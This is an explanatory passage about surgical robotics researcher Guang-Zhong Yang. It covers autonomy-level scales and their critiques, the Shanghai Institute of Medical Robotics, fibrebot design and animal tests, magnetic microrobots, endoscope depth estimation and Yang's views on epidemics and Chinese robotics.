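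A second weakness is that one number covers several separate things: who plans, who decides, who acts and who supervises. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, also published in 2017, uses only four steps: direct control, shared control, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. This avoids arguments about the boundaries between Levels 2, 3 and 4, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that follows the surgeon's plan from one that makes its own.

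The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in a 2017 technical report. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) describes a scheme that scores each function from 0 (manual) to 1 (autonomous) and combines the scores into an overall level.

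Combining the four scores into one number brings back the original problem, because it hides differences that the separate scores show. A robot that sews along a line the surgeon has drawn might score 1 for executing and 0 for everything else, for an average of 0.25. A planning system that works out the best pattern of stitches and leaves the sewing to the surgeon might score 1 for generating and 0 for everything else, which gives the same average. But the robot could tear the tissue, while the planning system could give bad advice that a surgeon might catch.

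Recent papers have therefore moved towards descriptions instead of single numbers. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who is accountable. *The robotic PIANO* (2026) goes further and calls for each automated function to come with the conditions it needs, the ways it can fail, a plan for handing control back and a named supervisor. Such a description would be much harder to remember than "Level 2", but more useful to a hospital.

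Yang's scale remains in use despite these criticisms, largely because it is simple. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* calls the version used by Lee and colleagues the most widely adopted system. But the scale has no official status, and *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) noted that surgical robots still had no universal standard comparable to the one for cars.

### Autonomous surgery in 2025 and 2026

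Robots already cut some tissues autonomously in routine care. *Surgery 4.0* gives the example of laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye in place before the lasers make the programmed cuts. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) describes dental robots that drill into the jaw or place an implant according to a plan, and classifies them as Level 2. The most advanced ones can also reach the site in the mouth on their own. Bone, teeth and a fixed eye suit this approach because they stay in their planned positions.

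Soft organs are much harder to operate on autonomously. In January 2022, *Science Robotics* published a paper on autonomous keyhole surgery to join sections of bowel. *The robotic PIANO* confirms that experimental robots have done this and parts of other soft-tissue operations under supervision and in controlled conditions. It adds that these results do not show that a robot could manage a whole operation or a patient. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) reports that robots using AI have imitated realistic surgery without human help, but that no robot has reached Level 5. In January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reported no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

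Perception is the main obstacle to moving autonomous surgical robots from the laboratory to the operating theatre. *At the cutting edge* (2025) treats a robot's ability to interpret and react to its surroundings as the key to Levels 4 and 5. According to *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (2026), hidden structures, changing light and deforming tissue can all cause systems that work well on carefully prepared data to fail. A robot also needs to recognise when it lacks enough information to continue.

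In January 2026 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot would surpass the best human surgeons within three years. Wei (2026), in *Will robots cut need for surgeons?*, contrasted this prediction with practice in Chinese hospitals, where surgeons entirely control the robots they use.

### Yang on ethics, privacy and hype

Yang returned to the editorial's themes in two later interviews. In a 2020 interview for *Coronavirus Pandemic*, IEEE Spectrum asked Yang, who was then calling for robots to help fight epidemics, about fears that governments and companies would use cameras and facial recognition to watch people more closely. He replied that respect for privacy and citizens' rights was very important, and that "we should not use technologies that will intrude in people's lives". He did not say which technologies he would consider intrusive. The question is relevant to his own research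 because his London group developed wearable sensors that record how patients move at home. He also warned against expecting a "magic cure" from technology in a crisis.

In the 2022 interview with Li, he said that the robotics field had to address regulatory, ethical and legal barriers as autonomy increased, before it was too late. He also criticised deep learning because it often turns a robot into a "black-box system" whose behaviour people only partly understand. He thought general intelligence for robots would be difficult to achieve, and recommended more research on explainable AI, meaning systems whose reasoning people can follow. Explainability would matter a good deal at Level 3, where the surgeon approves the robot's plan, because a surgeon who does not know the reasons for a plan is a weak safeguard.

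Yang told Li that roboticists have a responsibility to explain the real difficulties to the public and policy makers instead of "riding on the hype". In the same interview, however, he overstated how much his gaze-controlled robot had learned from surgeons.

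## The move to Shanghai and the Institute of Medical Robotics

Yang moved from London to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had earned his first degree. The university set up the Institute of Medical Robotics in 2017 as a platform shared by several departments, according to the university's *The Institute of Medical Robotics* (2021), and Yang became the institute's dean that December. In his 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum and his 2022 interview with Li, he did not say why he had left London.

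The institute took about a year to reach full operation. In March 2020 Yang told IEEE Spectrum that it had been in full operation for "just over a year", or since early 2019. In his founder's message of December 2024, he counted 2024 as the institute's sixth year, which fits this date.

### Size, structure and hospital links

In March 2020 Yang wanted to recruit 500 faculty members and graduate students within three years. It is unclear whether he succeeded. The one-sentence summary of the 2026 annual report on the Institute of Medical Robotics' homepage mentions a strong research team but gives no numbers. A headcount would also depend on who counts as a member, because master's students enrol through their supervisor's school, such as medicine or materials science. The plan coincided with the start of the pandemic. In his 2024 message, Yang wrote that the institute could at last move ahead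 without constant interruptions.

His present title is most likely founder and chief scientist. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's profile introduces him that way but later lists him as dean from 2017 to the "present". The profile is not reliably up to date, since it still lists him as editing *Science Robotics*. He was dean when Li interviewed him in 2022 but signed the 2024 message as "Founder", which suggests that he gave up the deanship in between. He remains a chair professor at the university.

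The institute has ten research centres. Three cover its main areas of application, which the Institute of Medical Robotics' *Research Centers* (2025) describes as follows:

- **Surgical robots.** These include flexible robots for the body's passages, tiny robots that deliver drugs, and robots that work inside a magnetic resonance scanner.
- **Rehabilitation and assistive robots.** Researchers work on soft exoskeletons, which patients wear to help them move, as well as artificial limbs, social robots and machines that lift or transfer patients.
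- **Hospital and laboratory automation.** This covers robots that deliver supplies, disinfect rooms or work in a pharmacy, and systems that run large numbers of laboratory tests.

The other seven centres work on underlying subjects such as materials, optics and robot vision. One of them also tests devices against Chinese standards for electrical safety and electromagnetic interference. This is useful because a prototype that works in the laboratory may be far from meeting product standards.

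The institute had joint clinical research centres with Shanghai's Chest Hospital by September 2019 and Shanghai General Hospital by January 2020, and has another with the Ninth People's Hospital. It claims breakthroughs in robots for urology and for surgery on the chest, mouth and face, but its descriptions of the partnerships offer little support for this. The Institute of Medical Robotics' *Shanghai General Hospital Joint Clinical Research Center* (2020) covers the hospital's history since 1864, and the institute's *Ninth People's Hospital Joint Clinical Research Center* deals with hospital mergers, but neither page mentions any robots or trials.

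A related organisation, the Shanghai Medical Robotics Innovation Center, handles the commercial side. The city's science commission approved it in 2021, with Weidong Chen, a frequent co-author of Yang's, as director. Several companies had already joined its incubator, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Shanghai Medical Robotics Innovation Center* (2021). The centre aimed to have its facilities in full use by 2022 and to link research, clinical use and manufacturing in one chain by 2030.

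### Five generations of surgical robots

Yang told Li that surgical robots had gone through four generations since the 1980s and that a fifth was on its way:

1. Engineers adapted industrial robot arms for tasks such as milling bone. This showed that a robot could take part in surgery, but paid little attention to the needs of the operating theatre.
2. They then designed robots specifically for keyhole surgery, including Zeus and da Vinci, with three-dimensional vision and instruments that bend at a wrist.
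3. Specialised robots followed, because an operation on the heart needs different equipment from one on the bladder. There are now robots for the spine, blood vessels, airways and gut.
4. Current robots combine scans from before and during the operation with real-time navigation. They work through several small cuts or just one.
5. The next robots will be small enough to reach early disease through natural openings, and will diagnose and treat it in one session.

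The argument for the fifth generation starts with better scans, which find tumours when they are still small. Many are deep in the body, where cutting a path to them could do more harm than the removal itself. A robot that goes in through the airways, gut or urinary tract needs no cut in the skin, which matters most for people in their eighties or with other illnesses. Yang also expected hospital stays to shorten, repeat visits to fall, and district hospitals to take on harder procedures.

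The generations overlap despite their numbering. The fifth is new because it combines small size, diagnosis and treatment. Its route into the body is not new, since the third generation already includes robots for the airways. The scheme also does not classify robots by autonomy. A surgeon could control every movement of a fifth-generation robot, which would put it at Level 0 on Yang's autonomy scale.

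### How a fibrebot works

Yang told Li that his own surgical research now focused mainly on fibrebots, very thin robots that combine imaging, sensing and movement. The most detailed account of one is *Fiberbots* (Abdelaziz, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), by an Imperial-led team that included Yang. It describes a plastic fibre less than 2 mm thick that bends when one side gets warm. The fibre has no motors, joints or tendons, so it avoids the slack that affected the snake-like robots in London.

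The team made it in much the same way as manufacturers make optical fibre. They 3D-printed a polycarbonate cylinder 40 mm wide and 20 cm long, with a wide channel down the middle and eight narrow ones around it. They softened the cylinder in a furnace and pulled it into a thin fibre while feeding a steel wire into each narrow channel. The volume of plastic stays the same, so the fibre's diameter *d* depends on the cylinder's diameter *D*, the speed *v*_in at which it enters the furnace and the speed *v*_out at which the fibre leaves:

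d = D √(v_in / v_out)

When the cylinder enters at 1 mm a minute and the fibre leaves at 400 mm a minute, the fibre is 40 × √(1/400) = 2 mm thick. At 600 mm a minute, it is about 1.6 mm thick. These settings turn one cylinder into 80 to 120 metres of fibre, so the paper's figure of "hundreds of meters" per draw would require a longer cylinder.

The researchers then cut the fibre into pieces of 10 to 15 cm and joined the wires in pairs at the tip, which gave them four heaters, one on each side. Current through one pair warms the plastic around it, so that side expands and the fibre bends away from it. To move the tip diagonally, the controller heats two neighbouring sides and divides the power between them. The movement is proportional to the power, which rises with the square of the voltage, so doubling the voltage moves the tip four times as far.

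Length has a large effect too. If one side is hotter than the other by Δ*T*, and the plastic expands by a fraction α per degree, a standard approximation for the movement *x* at the end of a free length *L* is

x ≈ α ΔT L² / 2d

Shortening the free part from 10 cm to 3.7 cm should therefore cut the movement to about a seventh, and Abdelaziz and colleagues measured a sixth. This loss of movement is a problem for surgery because a fibre in a cramped space has little room to move.

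In the laboratory, the fibre could move in steps of 30 micrometres, less than the width of most human hairs. The team tried three ways of steering it along a zigzag path:

| Steering method | Average error | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Planned voltages, corrected by hand after trial runs | Below 50 micrometres | 184 s |
| A microscope camera watching the tip | Below 10 micrometres | 244 s |
| Four temperature sensors on the fibre | 29 micrometres | 737 s |

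The camera method was the most accurate, but it needs a microscope in front of the tip, which is impossible inside a patient. Temperature sensors could go into the body with the fibre, but that method took over 12 minutes.

### Tests on tissue and in a pig

A fibrebot's hollow centre can carry other instruments. The team first used a microscope probe that images an area only a third of a millimetre across. The fibrebot moved the probe in a spiral over a sample of human bladder cancer for 140 seconds and collected enough pictures to build a continuous image of a much larger area. In another test, it guided a laser over a slice of mouse brain while a tube sucked up the smoke for chemical analysis. The results distinguished white matter from grey matter. A surgeon might one day use such a map to find the edge of a tumour and remove less healthy tissue.

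Abdelaziz and colleagues then tested the fibrebot in a live, anaesthetised pig, with 35 mm of it sticking out of a rigid keyhole instrument. Breathing can move the liver by 8 to 25 mm, so the anaesthetist paused the ventilator while still supplying oxygen. The fibrebot guided a laser around a circle on the bowel in 2 seconds and along a spiral on the liver in 30 seconds, without harming the pig's general condition. Such a pause in ventilation is safe for up to 8 minutes in healthy adults but only 2.7 minutes in obese ones, so the 12-minute zigzag with temperature sensors would take too long.

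Heat was the other main concern, since the surface of the fibre can exceed 80 °C. The team cooled the fibre with helium, held its hot side against the pig's liver and spleen for 5 or 10 seconds at temperatures up to 60 °C, and found no burns under the microscope. This is reassuring for brief contact, but a fibre might touch the wall of a narrow airway for much longer.

The team did not test the fibrebot in patients. In the pig experiment, they used keyhole surgery through the abdominal wall rather than the endoluminal surgery that Yang describes as the next generation. Abdelaziz and colleagues acknowledged that a flexible endoscope would be too unsteady to carry the fibrebot without extra support, such as a stabilising balloon.

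Yang has worked on other thin robots since moving to Shanghai. dblp lists a 2024 paper on magnetic "microfiberbots" for blocking blood vessels and a 2025 paper on small fibre-driven robots that sense force along their bodies.

### Magnetic microrobots that build instruments

Sensors on a fibre's surface make it more useful, but electronic circuits are easiest to make flat and are difficult to wrap around something as thin as a hair. In 2019, Yang's team in London developed a way to do this with tiny robots. *Floating magnetic microrobots for fiber functionalization*, by Barbot, Tan and colleagues, describes its use on fibres 140 to 830 micrometres thick.

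The flat circuit and the microrobots float on water. An operator steers the robots by moving a permanent magnet. Two of the robots respond differently to the magnetic field, so changing it brings them together or pushes them apart, which lets them work as a pair of tweezers. They grip the circuit, turn it to the right angle and release it against the fibre, where it sticks.

According to Lopatka in *magnetic tweezers construct miniature medical equipment*, the robots placed circuits to within about 5 micrometres and 4 degrees, whereas a slight hand tremor can cause an error of 1 mm. That is more than the circumference of a fibre 200 micrometres thick, which is 0.63 mm. The microrobots make instruments in a dish of water and never enter a patient.

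### Finding the way with one camera

A robot inside an airway has to determine how far away the walls are and how its camera has moved. The gaze-controlled robots in London calculated depth from two lenses a known distance apart. A thin endoscope often has room for only one lens, so software has to compare pictures taken as the camera moves.

This makes depth and movement hard to separate. When the camera moves 5 mm sideways, a wall 50 mm away shifts across the picture by the same amount as a wall 100 mm away does when the camera moves 10 mm. One camera can therefore recover the shape of a passage and the path through it, but needs other information to determine their true size.

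Software can learn to make these estimates from examples with known answers, but the exact depth of every point inside a living patient is hard to measure. Researchers therefore often use unsupervised learning, which does not need those answers. Usually, the software estimates the depth and the camera's movement, uses them to predict the next picture, and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. Wet tissue makes this harder because it moves and because bright reflections slide across it as the light moves. Smooth walls also have few landmarks to follow.

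In *Trimming-then-augmentation*, Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) tried to make the estimates more reliable by masking parts of the image, recovering them and then strengthening the useful features. They worked on image analysis and did not test a robot in patients. But a fifth-generation robot would need reliable estimates, because a surgeon cannot see directly where the tip is.

### Robots against epidemics

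Yang gave the 2020 interview from a hotel room in Shanghai, where he was isolating after a trip abroad. A small robot brought his meals, and hospitals were already using robots to disinfect rooms and deliver medicine. He feared there was no "sustained or coherent effort" to develop robots for infectious diseases, and that people would lose interest after the crisis.

He called on governments and funding agencies to plan for the next epidemic. He also wanted roboticists to organise competitions for infectious-disease robots, as they already did for disaster-response robots, and said he was "a bit disappointed" in himself for not having thought of this earlier. He urged researchers to work more closely with front-line doctors so that their robots would be safe, effective and quick to deploy.

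Around the same time, he and 12 researchers from abroad wrote an editorial in *Science Robotics* on how robots could help manage public health and infectious disease. Shanghai Jiao Tong University publicised it in *医疗机器人研究院杨广中教授与12位国外学者阐述机器人在管理公共卫生和传染病中的作用* (2020). In 2021, the journal published an editorial by Yang on life after COVID-19 and a review he co-wrote on progress in infectious-disease robots.

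Yang's most concrete proposal was an automated intensive-care ward. Its air pressure would be lower than outside, so air would flow in and germs would not drift out. Robots would do some tasks automatically, and staff would do others by remote control. He thought hospitals could also use these wards for infectious patients between epidemics.

There is little sign that the institute has built one. In April 2025 it still listed "intelligent ICUs" and capsules for moving patients as research interests. The research news on its homepage from April to October 2026 covers topics from materials for soft robots to a language model for psychiatrists, but does not mention an intensive-care ward. The plan seems to have lost momentum, much as Yang had feared, and to survive only as a research topic.

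### Advice to Chinese robotics

In the 2022 interview, Yang said people in China were more receptive to robots than people elsewhere and praised the country's many surgical robot start-ups. But he wanted Chinese researchers to do more original and fundamental work, so that the country would become "a leader rather than a follower". He also recommended using China's large research infrastructure for problems that other countries would struggle to tackle on the same scale, and gave the space programme as an example.

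Yang wanted medical robots to cost less, so that they would benefit the whole population and not only "the privileged few". The fibrebot goes some way towards this because it is made of common plastic and steel wire, but the surgical laser and mass spectrometer that the team used with it are still expensive.

Finally, Yang urged roboticists not to follow trends. His example was farm robots. He had been arguing for more work on them because China's population is ageing and agriculture may run short of workers. He was more interested in machines that would help farmers use less fertiliser, weedkiller and pesticide than in ones that pick apples.
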